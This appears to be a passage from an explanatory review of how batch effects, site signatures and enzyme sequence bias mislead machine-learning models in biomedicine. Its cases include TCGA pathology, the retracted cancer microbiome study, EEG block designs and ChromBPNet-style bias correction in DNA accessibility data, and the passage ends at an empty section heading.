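The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American public collection of tumour samples from many hospitals, is one of the largest sources of digital slides. Researchers have used it to train networks that predict traits a pathologist cannot normally read from a slide, such as which genes have mutated or how long the patient will live. When a network successfully predicts a mutation, the implied claim is that the mutation changes how the tissue looks.

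Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures*, asked how much of this success came from recognising the hospital. Survival, gene activity and mutations varied substantially between the hospitals that submitted tissue from more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. Networks could also easily identify the hospital from the slides. Many developers adjust slides to a standard colour scheme to prevent this, but the networks still recognised the hospital afterwards.

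The team then compared ordinary splits with splits grouped by hospital, and found that the ordinary splits gave over-optimistic scores for predicting survival, mutations and tumour stage. Networks could also infer patients' ethnicity from the hospital signature, since hospitals serve different populations. A lower score under a grouped split does not prove that the tissue holds no information about the trait, because slides from an unfamiliar hospital are harder even for a network that relies on real anatomy.

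In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) tried to measure how much networks rely on recognising a slide's source. They trained networks to distinguish two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on TCGA slides. In one experiment, they trained on slides from three sources and tested on slides from a fourth, Johns Hopkins University. They then added only adenocarcinoma slides from Johns Hopkins to the training data and repeated the test. The added slides should help a network that examines the tumour, but a network that recognises the source will learn to associate Johns Hopkins with adenocarcinoma and misclassify squamous cancers from there.

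| Network | Errors on adenocarcinoma, before | After | Errors on squamous cancer, before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50% | 7% | 14% | 71% | 1.00 |
| ResNet | 48% | 15% | 19% | 51% | 0.65 |
| DenseNet | 45% | 7% | 22% | 71% | 0.88 |

The figures are averages over five training runs. The score is the rise in errors on the withheld cancer minus the rise in errors on the added one. For EfficientNet that is (0.71 − 0.14) − (0.07 − 0.50) = 1.00, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 2 is the maximum. When Kheiri and colleagues added only squamous slides from Johns Hopkins, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.35. At another source, one EfficientNet score was 0.13.

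These numbers measure how readily a network learns a link between source and diagnosis that the researchers built into the training data, not how far published TCGA models relied on the links already there. A network could also score above zero without recognising Johns Hopkins if it favoured adenocarcinoma everywhere because it had seen more of it. Checking whether the network also favours adenocarcinoma on slides from the other sources would separate the two explanations.

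### A blood test for ovarian cancer

Scientists studying blood proteins had run into the same trouble two decades earlier. Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, so an early blood test could save lives. In *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) analyzed blood samples with a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by weight and measures the amount at each of about 15,000 points. A search program chose a handful of points that together separated 50 women with ovarian cancer from 50 without it. The team then classified 116 further samples without knowing the diagnoses and correctly identified all 50 cancers and 63 of the 66 others, though nobody knew which proteins produced the pattern.

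Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, re-examined data from three ovarian cancer experiments that another research group had posted online. The points in the spectrum that separated cancers from controls well in one experiment did not do so in the others. In one experiment, the laboratory seemed to have changed its procedure partway through. In another, cancers differed from controls even in regions of the spectrum that contained only noise. No protein could cause that difference, which suggests that the laboratory had handled the two groups of samples differently. The calibration of molecular weights looked doubtful in all three experiments.

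The 2002 study concealed the diagnoses, which stops analysts from adjusting their answers but does not help if the cancer and control samples in the concealed set were also handled differently in the laboratory. The reanalysis shows that the published patterns could not support a claim about cancer biology. Its findings came from different experiments, so they do not establish that a single artefact produced the 2002 result.

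The original team, Liotta, Petricoin and colleagues, objected in 2005 that outside analysts needed to communicate with the people who had produced public data before drawing conclusions from it. The request was reasonable, because a posted file rarely records how the samples were run. But in making it, the team also conceded that the processing history matters for interpreting the pattern, and a reader who had only the published paper could not have known that history.

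### Microbes that seemed to identify cancers

A well-documented case of this kind began with a search for microbes in tumours. A sequencing machine reads DNA or RNA in short pieces called reads. Nearly all the reads from a tumour are human, but a few may come from bacteria or viruses living there. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) looked for these microbial reads in 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA).

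The analysis began with the 7.2% of reads that TCGA's own processing had failed to match to the human genome. A program called Kraken cut each of these into strings of 31 letters and looked for exact matches in a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. This produced a table of the number of reads assigned to each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in each sample.

Because the data came from eight sequencing centres and had large batch effects, the team corrected it before training any models. Models trained on a random 70% of the corrected data and tested on the other 30% distinguished most cancer types from all the others. Models also identified cancers, including early-stage ones, from microbial DNA in patients' blood. Many results held after the team discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data as possible contamination. In a separate experiment, the team sequenced new blood plasma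 from 100 cancer patients and 69 people without cancer in a single batch, with strict contamination controls, and could again tell the groups apart.

The *Nature* paper proposed a new kind of cancer test. It had 610 citations by June 2024 and was the basis for a start-up, Micronoma, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024).

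Some of the microbes the models relied on were odd. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that the most important genus for recognising bladder cancer was *Leucothrix*, which mostly lives on seaweed. For prostate cancer it was *Ignicoccus*, which lives in hot vents on the sea floor, and the top feature for one adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. The list of important features served the same purpose here as the heatmap did for the horse pictures, and some features were implausible enough to make experts suspicious. Others, such as human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, made sense, and Poore and colleagues cited them as evidence that the models had found real biology.

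### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, checked the counts using the raw reads for three cancers. They matched the supposedly non-human reads against a newer, more complete human genome and found that, on average, between 1.4 and 3.3 million reads per sample were human. They removed those reads and recounted the microbes, using a database that included the human genome and only finished microbial genomes. In 156 bladder samples, the three genera that had seemed most abundant nearly vanished.

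| Genus | Average reads per sample, 2020 paper | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Many public bacterial genomes are unfinished drafts, and some contain stretches of human DNA from the people or laboratories that handled the bacteria. Poore and colleagues included thousands of drafts in their Kraken database but left out the human genome. Human reads therefore had no correct entry to match, and Kraken assigned them to whichever bacteria had the stray human sequence.

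Gihawi and colleagues showed this with a single bladder tumour. Using a database of every *Streptococcus* genome available in 2016, Kraken classified 1,434,287 read pairs as *Streptococcus*, but 98.1% of those reads matched human DNA. When the team added the human genome to the database, the number of pairs classified as *Streptococcus* fell to 10,792.

Miscounting could also have introduced a batch effect. TCGA staff had matched reads to one of two versions of the human genome, depending on when they processed a sample, so the number of human reads left over to be mistaken for bacteria could have varied with the processing date. But miscounting alone does not mean that the models had no real signal to use, because counts assigned to the wrong organism can still differ between cancers, perhaps even for a biological reason. The second criticism was about the source of the models' accuracy.

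### How a correction can create a signal

In the original table, *Hepandensovirus* had zero reads in 17,624 of the 17,625 samples used for modelling and two reads in the other, so no model could have learned anything from it. None of the 79 adrenal tumours contained the virus, but after the batch correction 71 of them had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other samples had a value that low or lower. A simple cutoff at that value could therefore find 90% of the adrenal tumours while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.5% of the other samples.

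To find out how widespread the problem was, Gihawi and colleagues selected genera and samples for which every original count was zero, then replaced the zeros with the values that the correction had assigned. Using the original team's code, they trained one classifier on these values for each of 32 cancer types. The median classifier detected 94% of the tumours of its target type and correctly rejected 90% of the rest. Fourteen of the 32 matched or exceeded the AUROC of the published models.

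The correction had two steps. The first, called Voom, converted counts to a logarithmic scale. The second, supervised normalisation, estimated how much each technical factor had shifted the measurements and subtracted the shift, while trying to preserve a difference that the user had declared to be biological. In the simplest case there is one disease and one batch. Let d be 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for others, and let b be 1 for samples from the batch and 0 for others. The method assumes that

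measured value = μ + β·d + γ·b + noise

where β is the true effect of the disease and γ the true effect of the batch. It estimates γ from the data, calls the estimate γ̂, and subtracts γ̂·b:

corrected value = μ + β·d + (γ − γ̂)·b + noise

If the estimate γ̂ is accurate, subtracting it removes the batch effect. But if most patients with the disease were in the same batch, it is hard to tell whether the disease or the batch caused a difference, so γ̂ can be badly wrong. The error (γ − γ̂) then remains in every sample from that batch, including most samples from patients with the disease. The error may be small in one measurement, but a classifier can combine the errors from hundreds of measurements.

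Tonkin-Hill (2023), in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, simulated 500 species in 200 samples from four batches, with no difference between two made-up diseases. Supervised normalisation worked when the diseases were spread evenly across batches. When one disease was more common in some batches, the corrected samples separated into false disease clusters.

TCGA had the kind of uneven design that causes this. Zhu and colleagues count ten cancer types whose data came only from the sequencing centre at the University of North Carolina. Poore and colleagues had noted in their methods section that some cancer types were entirely confounded with a centre, so they could not set the program to preserve cancer type. They set it to preserve sample type instead, such as tumour, blood or normal tissue.

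That choice weakens the simplest version of the criticism, because nobody gave the program the cancer types. Tonkin-Hill acknowledged this after the original team raised it, but added that sample type was also strongly correlated with hospital and other technical factors. The program also removed the estimated effects of 191 tissue sources, and errors in those estimates could have left a signal of which cancers each source supplied. Gihawi and colleagues could not say which step had gone wrong, only that uninformative data had become informative after processing.

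Batch correction can also remove real biological differences. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of rare precancerous cells in which batch correction merged those cells with their normal neighbours and erased the difference the researchers were looking for.

### The reply and the retraction

The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). Its main test compared models trained on raw and corrected data within each of seven sequencing centres. If the correction had created the signal, the models trained on raw data should have done worse, but both sets of models had equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar genera. A newer correction method designed for microbial data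 gave similar results.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues also searched their original database and found human sequences in only about 1% of its genomes. They noted that the critics had never tested that database and had relied on a more complete human genome that did not exist in 2020. They then removed human reads more thoroughly and repeated the analysis, including with the critics' pipeline, and still found differences between cancer types.

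The comparison with raw data is strong evidence that the correction did not create all of the models' accuracy, but it does not show that the remaining signal came from microbes in tumours. The raw counts still contained the misassigned human reads, and samples sequenced at one centre came from different hospitals and different parts of the body. Tonkin-Hill examined an earlier version of the same argument, based on three cancers sequenced at Harvard, and found that the cancers also differed by hospital. When Tonkin-Hill used normal tissue as a control on the original counts, the samples no longer clustered by cancer type. However, normal tissue is an imperfect control, since cancer-related bacteria might live there too. This control also had less effect on the critics' recounted data.

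The 1% figure still amounts to about 600 of the 59,974 genomes, and a single contaminated genome can collect reads from every sample. The objection about newer tools is a fair defence against blame, but it doesn't make the counts correct. Zhu and colleagues also note that Kraken's standard database includes the human genome, so some protection was available at the time.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. According to the retraction notice, expert review confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were "no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, the paper's senior scientist, said through a university spokesperson that the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

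The argument about the correction continued. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, argued that the zeros had not been as empty as they looked. Both had co-authored the 2024 reply. They used a standard conversion, the centred log ratio, which replaces a microbe's share of a sample x_i with

clr(x_i) = ln(x_i / g(x))

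where g(x) is the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample. Since zero has no logarithm, analysts first add a tiny number, here one millionth. A missing microbe then gets a value that depends entirely on the rest of the sample. In a simulation in which sick and healthy samples had geometric means of about 0.018 and 0.0009, a microbe that was absent from every sample ended up near −9.8 in one group and −6.8 in the other. The conversion never uses the labels or any other sample, so it cannot leak the answer.

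The same conversion reproduced the pattern in three of the four examples Gihawi and colleagues described in detail. Austin and Korem concluded that the critics had not proved an error in the correction, but said that their own work had not ruled one out and that they were not defending the 2020 findings.

Austin and Korem's argument does not explain why 71 adrenal tumours share one value to nine decimal places, since the centred log ratio gives each sample its own value. Even if they are right, a model that relies on the *Hepandensovirus* column would be responding to some overall property of the sample, such as how many kinds of microbe the software reported. As they warn, concluding from the list of important features that a shrimp virus marks adrenal cancer would still be a spurious discovery. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, answered for the critics that nothing in the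 new paper contradicted their results, and challenged the pair to replicate the link between kidney cancer and *Thiorhodospira*, a bacterium from a Siberian soda lake. Austin and Korem had made no biological claim for that link, so the challenge did not address their argument.

At least a dozen other studies had used the 2020 data. One of them predicted patients' outcomes and which drugs would help them. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew it in *Retraction Note* after they repeated the analysis with an updated method and could not reproduce the results.

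Evidence has since accumulated for a much smaller set of cancer microbes. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* recounted the microbes in 5,734 TCGA samples from 25 cancers and found that most of the earlier counts were greatly inflated, often by a factor of more than 1,000. Papillomavirus still appeared in cervical cancer after such recounting, according to Zhu and colleagues. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* sorted reported links by statistical reliability and classified many as false leads. It also identified *Streptococcus anginosus* as a trustworthy signal, and laboratory experiments, which the 2020 models lacked, showed that this bacterium makes oral cancer cells grow faster.

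### Reading pictures from brain waves

In brain research, a batch can be a stretch of time within one recording. *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues, 2017) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, to record six volunteers as they viewed 2,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object. A network trained on the recordings identified which kind of object a volunteer was viewing with about 83% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Later papers used similar data to generate pictures of what people were supposedly seeing.

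The volunteers had seen all 50 photographs of each kind of object in a row, at half a second each, so each kind had its own 25-second block. EEG signals drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, so readings from the same block resemble each other. The researchers had split each block's photographs between the training and test sets. A network could therefore recognise the block from the drift and give the right answer without detecting anything about the object.

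Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021), in *The perils and pitfalls of block design for EEG classification experiments*, repeated the experiment with each kind of picture in its own block and with the kinds in random order, a comparison with the same logic as Pfungst's tests on the horse. Classifiers succeeded with the blocks and failed with the random order. The team also labelled the random-order recordings falsely, as though the pictures had appeared in blocks. Classifiers could learn these false labels, which matched the time of the recording but not the pictures on the screen.

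The original group disputed this. In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo and colleagues (2020) reanalysed their data with other methods and reported about 50% accuracy, lower than before but still far above chance. They also tried to classify recordings from the blank screens between blocks, when no picture was shown but slow drift should still be present, and accuracy was at or near chance. They concluded that drift had contributed little in their short sessions, and that Li and colleagues had found so much of it because they ran sessions that were too long.

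The blank-screen test is evidence against a large effect of drift in those recordings. It is not conclusive, because in the original data the kind of picture still coincided perfectly with the time, and the group's own random-order experiment also gave accuracy near chance. The group attributes such failures to the difficulty of the rapid design, in which the brain's response to one picture may overlap with its response to the next. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021) tested whether more data would overcome that difficulty. They recorded one person viewing 1,000 pictures of each of 40 kinds in random order. Even with 40,000 recordings, their classifiers did only slightly better than chance.

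## Enzyme and sequencing bias in models of DNA

Some confounds come from the measuring tool itself, and rearranging the samples doesn't remove them. Biologists find out which parts of its DNA a cell is using by cutting the DNA with enzymes and recording where the cuts fall. The enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others. A neural network that predicts the cuts from the DNA sequence therefore learns the enzyme's preferences as well as facts about the cell, and an attribution map of the network mixes the two.

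Testing on new data doesn't expose this mixture. An enzyme's preference depends on the DNA sequence, which is the network's input, so learning that preference improves predictions just as much on held-out chromosomes or on data from another laboratory that used the same protocol.

### How enzymes map open DNA

A human cell winds its DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes, each holding about 150 bases, or DNA letters. Where a cell switches genes on or off, the packing opens and proteins called transcription factors attach. Each transcription factor recognises a short DNA pattern called a motif. Motifs are abundant, but transcription factors occupy only a small fraction of them in any one kind of cell, so the sequence alone doesn't show where the proteins bind.

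Biologists use several enzymes to find which DNA is exposed. DNase-seq uses DNase I, which cuts DNA much faster where it is open than where it is packed. ATAC-seq uses Tn5, which inserts short pieces of known DNA wherever it can reach. MNase-seq uses micrococcal nuclease (MNase), which digests the exposed DNA between nucleosomes and leaves nucleosome-sized fragments. The laboratory then sequences the ends of the fragments and maps them to the genome. The counts of ends at each base form a profile, and a region with many ends is a peak. Inside a peak, an attached protein can shield the DNA beneath it. *Identification of transcription factor binding sites using ATAC-seq* (2019) defines the resulting footprints as small regions where the count suddenly drops. Footprints seemed to offer a way to locate most transcription factors with one experiment.

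That hope depended on the enzymes cutting all exposed DNA alike. Koohy, Down and Hubbard (2013), in *Chromatin Accessibility Data Sets Show Bias Due to Sequence Specificity*, lined up the sequences around DNase I cuts in five human cell lines and found a strong preference for certain sequences. Copying and sequencing also distort such data, typically by undercounting fragments that are very high or very low in the bases G and C. But in most samples made with the University of Washington's protocol, the strongest preference was for a base just outside the sequenced fragment. That base was gone before the DNA was copied and sequenced, so only the cutting could explain the preference. Data from the same cells made without DNase I showed no comparable preference. Duke University's protocol gave a somewhat different pattern, perhaps because it uses a second cutting enzyme.

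### Footprints without proteins

He, Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Refined DNase-seq protocol and data analysis reveals intrinsic bias*, concluded that the cutting patterns at many transcription factor binding sites came from DNase I's own sequence preference, not from an attached protein. Researchers usually average the cuts across thousands of aligned sites for one transcription factor. The sites share a motif, so the enzyme cuts them in the same way, while the effects of differences in the surrounding sequence cancel out. The average therefore shows a clear, repeatable pattern whether or not a protein is there, which makes it easy to mistake for evidence of binding.

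A bias can also hide a real footprint. In the made-up example below, 100 cuts fall across four neighbouring bases. The measured share at each base is the share an unbiased enzyme would produce, multiplied by the real enzyme's preference and rescaled so that the four shares add up to 100%.

| Situation | Enzyme without preferences | Enzyme's preference | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protein attached | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 40, 10, 10, 40 | 40, 10, 10, 40 |
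| Protein on the middle two bases | 40, 10, 10, 40 | 10, 40, 40, 10 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |

Researchers then disagreed about whether correcting for the bias helps to find binding sites. Madrigal (2015), in *On Accounting for Sequence-Specific Bias in Genome-Wide Chromatin Accessibility Experiments*, reviewed the conflicting results. One group could predict DNase I's cutting patterns from the frequencies of four-base sequences alone, which supported He and colleagues. Another found that correction did not significantly improve the identification of binding sites. A third found that correction added very little for a broad range of transcription factors, possibly because the group's software examined 100 to 150 bases on either side of each motif and the bias matters most within the motif.

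The benchmark was also unsuitable, because most groups checked their results against ChIP-seq, which uses an antibody to pull out one protein with the DNA attached to it and cannot locate the protein to the exact base. Madrigal notes that searching only for motifs inside open regions had done as well as CENTIPEDE, a program that also used the shape of the cuts. So a program can predict binding well from the motif and the openness of the region even if the footprint it displays is an artefact. Studies that measured only predictive accuracy could not show whether proteins had made the footprints.

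In *Intrinsic bias estimation for improved analysis of bulk and single-cell chromatin accessibility*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined a published map of about 4.5 million human footprints, drawn from 243 DNase-seq samples. The average cutting pattern had two spikes inside the footprint, and the team's estimate of DNase I's cutting preference at the same places had two spikes in line with the measured ones. They describe this as a possible contribution of bias but did not dismiss the map. Accounting for the estimated bias improved their inference of which footprints a transcription factor occupied.

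### Estimating the preference

One way to correct the data is to reweight the cuts before any further analysis. Martins, Walavalkar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal correction of enzymatic sequence bias reveals molecular signatures of protein/DNA interactions*, describe a program called seqOutBias that does this. It considers the short sequence j around each cut, for example six bases, and multiplies the count by

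α(j) = (share of genome positions with sequence j) / (share of cuts with sequence j)

If a six-base sequence occupies 0.02% of the positions but receives 0.1% of the cuts, α is 0.2, so five cuts count as one. The program can exclude condensed regions when it calculates the percentage of positions, since the enzyme may not have been able to reach them.

The method needs an estimate for every possible sequence. There are 4,096 sequences of six bases but more than a million of ten, and most experiments have too few reads to estimate a million values reliably. Hu and colleagues replaced the table of separate estimates with a linear model built from single bases and neighbouring pairs, which has 12k − 8 parameters for a sequence of length k, or 112 for ten bases. Sequences of ten bases gave the best estimates for both DNase I and Tn5.

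A more direct method is to remove all the proteins from DNA and cut it with the same enzyme. No transcription factor can leave a footprint on this naked DNA, so any pattern must come from the enzyme or the later laboratory steps. This control requires an extra experiment, which many laboratories skip. Hu and colleagues found that mitochondrial DNA, which has no nucleosomes and which most researchers discard, can serve as a substitute. Bias estimates from mitochondrial DNA correlated with those from naked DNA at above 0.9 in every sample they tested, and about 50,000 mitochondrial reads were enough.

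### A network that learned Tn5's preference

Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025), in *ChromBPNet*, trained a neural network on uncorrected ATAC-seq data from K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. The network receives 2,114 bases of DNA and predicts the total number of cuts in the middle 1,000 and the profile, which is the probability that a cut falls at each base. Predicting the two separately later made it possible to find the bias.

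The network did well on chromosomes held out of training, although related sequences can occur on both sides of such a split. The correlation between predicted and measured totals was 0.70, and the predicted profiles agreed with the measurements almost as well as two random halves of the data agreed with each other. The AUROC for separating peaks from background was 0.98, and none of these scores indicated a problem.

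The team then calculated how much each base contributed to the output, using a method called DeepLIFT. It compares the output f for a sequence x with the output for a reference sequence and divides the difference among the bases:

f(x) − f(reference) = Σ_i c_i

The references were 20 shuffled copies of x that kept the frequency of each pair of neighbouring bases. For the total count, c_i is the score of base i. The profile has 1,000 outputs, so the team weighted the contribution C_i,j of base i to each output position j by the predicted probability p_j of a cut there:

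C_i = Σ_j p_j · C_i,j

They scored 30,000 randomly chosen peaks in this way. A program called TF-MODISco extracted the high-scoring stretches, lined them up and grouped similar ones into motifs.

The count scores produced the motifs of transcription factors known to open DNA in K562 cells, such as CTCF, SP1, and GATA1 with its partner TAL1. The profile scores produced several motifs that matched no known transcription factor, and the most prominent of these strongly resembled Tn5's sequence preference. Real motifs also appeared, but they were rarer and distorted. Someone who looked only at the profile scores could have reported the unmatched motifs as new regulatory patterns. When the team repeated the analysis with DNase-seq, they found a single motif that matched DNase I's preference. It was weaker and again appeared only in the profile scores.

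The two sets of scores differ because the number of cuts a region receives depends mostly on how open it is, while the enzyme's preference mostly affects which bases inside the region receive them.

The way reads are shifted during data preparation could also distort the learned motif. Tn5 works in pairs and inserts its two pieces of DNA nine bases apart, so analysts usually shift reads by +4 bases on one strand and −5 on the other to find the centre of the insertion. Pampari and colleagues found that this left the strands misaligned by one base. A simple network trained on such data learned a distorted version of Tn5's preference, and shifting by +4 and −4 instead corrected it.

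### A separate model for the enzyme

To separate the enzyme's effects from the biology, Pampari and colleagues trained a bias model, a small network that predicts only the distortion the experiment adds. They trained it on closed DNA, where transcription factors are largely absent but stray cuts still occur. Each prediction depends on only about 80 nearby bases. They then tested the model on peaks, which it had not seen in training. It reproduced the shapes of the profiles well, but its predictions of total counts had a correlation of −0.16 with the measurements. Tn5's preference therefore explained much of where the cuts fell but almost nothing about how many there were.

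They next froze the bias model, so that further training could not change it, and combined it with a second, larger network. For the profile, they multiply the two predictions at each base i:

p_i = p_TF,i · p_bias,i, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

For the total count, they add them:

n = n_TF + γ · n_bias

Here "TF" marks the larger network, which should learn the transcription factors' motifs, and γ adjusts for the difference in counts between open and closed DNA. The team first scales the frozen bias model to fit the data, then trains the larger network on the signal that the bias model does not account for. To correct a prediction, they disconnect the bias model and keep only p_TF and n_TF. They call the combined system ChromBPNet.

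With the bias model connected, ChromBPNet predicted the K562 data as well as the plain network had, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either, even though they attributed the same cuts to different causes. In GM12878, a line of human immune cells, the corrected profile scores from 30,000 peaks contained the motifs of transcription factors important in those cells and no Tn5 motifs. The transcription factor motifs agreed with the count scores. At one peak where CTCF binds, the corrected profile revealed a footprint at the motif that neither the measured profile nor the uncorrected prediction had shown.

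The best evidence that the correction removes false footprints comes from GM12878 cells, which do not make GATA transcription factors, so GATA1 motifs should leave no footprint there. Pampari and colleagues inserted the GATA1 motif into many random sequences, had the network predict the cuts, and averaged the results. The uncorrected predictions repeated the error that He and colleagues described, with a footprint identical to the one the bias model produced by itself. The corrected predictions had no footprint.

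The team also tested the correction by comparing DNase I and Tn5 profiles from the same cells. The two enzymes have different preferences, so their profiles should become more alike if the correction works. The team compared profiles at 30,000 peaks in K562 using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap.

| Profiles compared | Distance between ATAC-seq and DNase-seq |
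|---|---|
| Measured | 0.81 |
| Predicted, enzyme bias included | 0.58 |
| Predicted, enzyme bias removed | 0.26 |

The first drop comes from smoothing out random scatter in the counts, since those predictions still contain the bias. The second comes from removing the bias. The corrected footprints kept their detail, so the correction did not bring the two experiments closer together simply by flattening every profile. Footprint depth varied between transcription factors, and the depths in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.98. DNase-seq footprints also remained narrower, as expected, because DNase I is the smaller enzyme.

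Other results support ChromBPNet without testing its correction for Tn5 bias. Its scores for CTCF motifs had a correlation above 0.89 with those from a network trained on CTCF ChIP-seq, an experiment that does not use Tn5. But these were count scores, which Tn5 bias had barely affected even before correction.

### Which DNA should a bias model learn from?

Bias models worked less well when trained on naked DNA than on closed DNA from living cells. When Pampari and colleagues trained a bias model on naked DNA, its motifs had more A and T at certain positions. ChromBPNet with this bias model removed Tn5's preference only partly, and its corrected scores were contaminated with patterns rich in G and C. A bias model trained on closed DNA from a different cell line, the liver cancer line HepG2, did not cause this contamination in GM12878.

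These results are consistent with the close agreement that Hu and colleagues found between naked and mitochondrial DNA, because two sets of estimates can correlate above 0.9 and still differ slightly at particular positions, and a network can learn a slight, consistent difference as a motif. Mitochondrial DNA also lacks nucleosomes, so it may share any shortcoming that naked DNA has as a stand-in for nuclear DNA. The naked DNA data came from a public archive, so differences in laboratory procedure might also explain part of the mismatch. Pampari and colleagues advise rechecking the motifs whenever someone moves a bias model to another dataset.

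They also tested two established correction programs, TOBIAS and HINT-ATAC, by training plain networks on data the programs had corrected. Tn5's preference was still partly visible in both networks. The comparison favours the new method, but the method's developers chose the tests.

### Bias as a diagonal band

Recognising an enzyme's motif requires knowing roughly what the enzyme prefers. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies bias by how far a sequence's effect on cutting extends. A transcription factor that opens DNA affects cuts over hundreds of bases, while an enzyme responds only to the few bases around the cut site.

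Their method, pairwise influence by sequence attribution (PISA), calculates a separate attribution map for each output position. The score P_i→j is the contribution of input base i to the prediction at position j. On a grid with i along the bottom and j up the side, a motif that affects predictions at distant positions appears as a vertical stripe, while an enzyme's preference appears as a band along the diagonal, where i and j are nearly equal. An ordinary attribution map cannot show this difference because it gives each base one score for the whole output.

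The team tried PISA on ATAC-seq data from fruit fly embryos, at a stretch of DNA with three motifs for Zelda, a protein that opens packed DNA. In the uncorrected network, a strong diagonal band overshadowed three faint stripes. The bias model showed only the band, and the corrected network showed only the stripes. To measure the band, the team averaged the scores at each distance Δ from the diagonal:

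BAT(Δ) = mean over i of P_i→i+Δ

The uncorrected network and the bias model had a tall spike within about 10 bases of zero, and the corrected network had none.

### Separating MNase from the nucleosomes

ChromBPNet's bias correction is hard to apply to MNase-seq because it needs regions that contain the enzyme's preference but not the biological signal. In MNase-seq that signal is the position of nucleosomes, which cover most of the genome, so such regions are hard to find. DNA sequence also affects both the enzyme and the signal, since MNase strongly prefers to cut near the bases A and T, and the flexibility of DNA, which affects where nucleosomes form, depends on its sequence.

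McAnany and colleagues solved this with the two ends of each fragment. They trained a network on yeast data to predict the left and right ends (in technical terms, the 5′ and 3′ ends) as two separate profiles. If a base helps to position a nucleosome, it moves the whole nucleosome and affects both ends alike. If it only attracts the enzyme, it affects the end beside it and not the other, about 150 bases away. Let M_left(i) and M_right(i) be the PISA scores of base i for the two ends of a nucleosome, I(i) the part due to the nucleosome's position, and B_left(i) the part due to MNase's preference at the left end. For a base near the left end,

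M_left(i) = I(i) + B_left(i)

M_right(i) = I(i)

and therefore

B_left(i) = M_left(i) − M_right(i)

The same subtraction, with left and right exchanged, gives the bias at the right end.

The team had to align the two maps before subtracting one from the other. They tried different shifts, ignoring the region near the diagonal, and the maps matched best at 179 bases, close to the average fragment length. Any shift between 174 and 184 worked well. After the subtraction, they set every score more than 13 bases from the diagonal to zero. PISA scores for one output position add up to the network's prediction there, apart from a constant, so summing the remaining scores gave a synthetic profile of MNase's preference. They trained a bias model on this profile and combined it with a second network, as in ChromBPNet. Scores from 1,500 regions were enough to train the bias model.

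The assumption that a base affects both ends equally is approximate, because the enzyme sometimes digests part of a nucleosome and moves only one end. Restricting the data to fragments of uniform size did not change the bias model's performance.

The team compared this subtraction method with two alternatives, a bias model trained on MNase-treated naked DNA and data reweighted by seqOutBias. Both alternatives reduced the band, seqOutBias considerably, but neither reduced it as much as subtraction did.

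The correction also changed the list of motifs. The bias model alone learned many patterns related to MNase's preference, especially transitions from AT-rich to GC-rich DNA. The uncorrected network learned real motifs as well, but they were hard to distinguish from the artefacts. The corrected network's motifs were recognisable and already known to affect nucleosomes, including the binding sites of the proteins Abf1 and Reb1, the sequence CGCG, and runs of A. The Abf1 and Reb1 motifs influenced nucleosomes over about 750 bases, far beyond the range of an enzyme's preference.

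### Edits to living yeast

To test the corrected network experimentally, McAnany and colleagues used it to redesign a stretch of yeast DNA near the gene *PHO5*. In normal conditions, a nucleosome covers a strong binding site for the protein Pho4. A search program looked for up to three single-base changes that would uncover the site without altering it. In the design the team describes in most detail, two of the changes created a new Abf1 motif, and the network predicted that the nucleosome would move to the right.

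The team made the changes in living yeast with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and repeated the MNase-seq experiment. The nucleosome moved to the right and uncovered the site, as predicted, while most of its neighbours stayed in place. They also tested two other designs. In one, the nucleosome moved left, as predicted. In the other, the network's prediction of a stable nucleosome at the site did not match the experiment.

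Because the experiment changed the DNA, it is stronger evidence than any attribution map of unedited DNA. It used MNase to check a network trained on MNase data, but the enzyme's local preference for a few altered bases could not account for the shift of a whole nucleosome. Three designs are too few to estimate how often the network is right. The team also did not test designs from an uncorrected network, so the experiment does not show how much the correction helped. The result for Abf1 confirms an effect that biologists already knew about.

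### When a bias model absorbs real motifs

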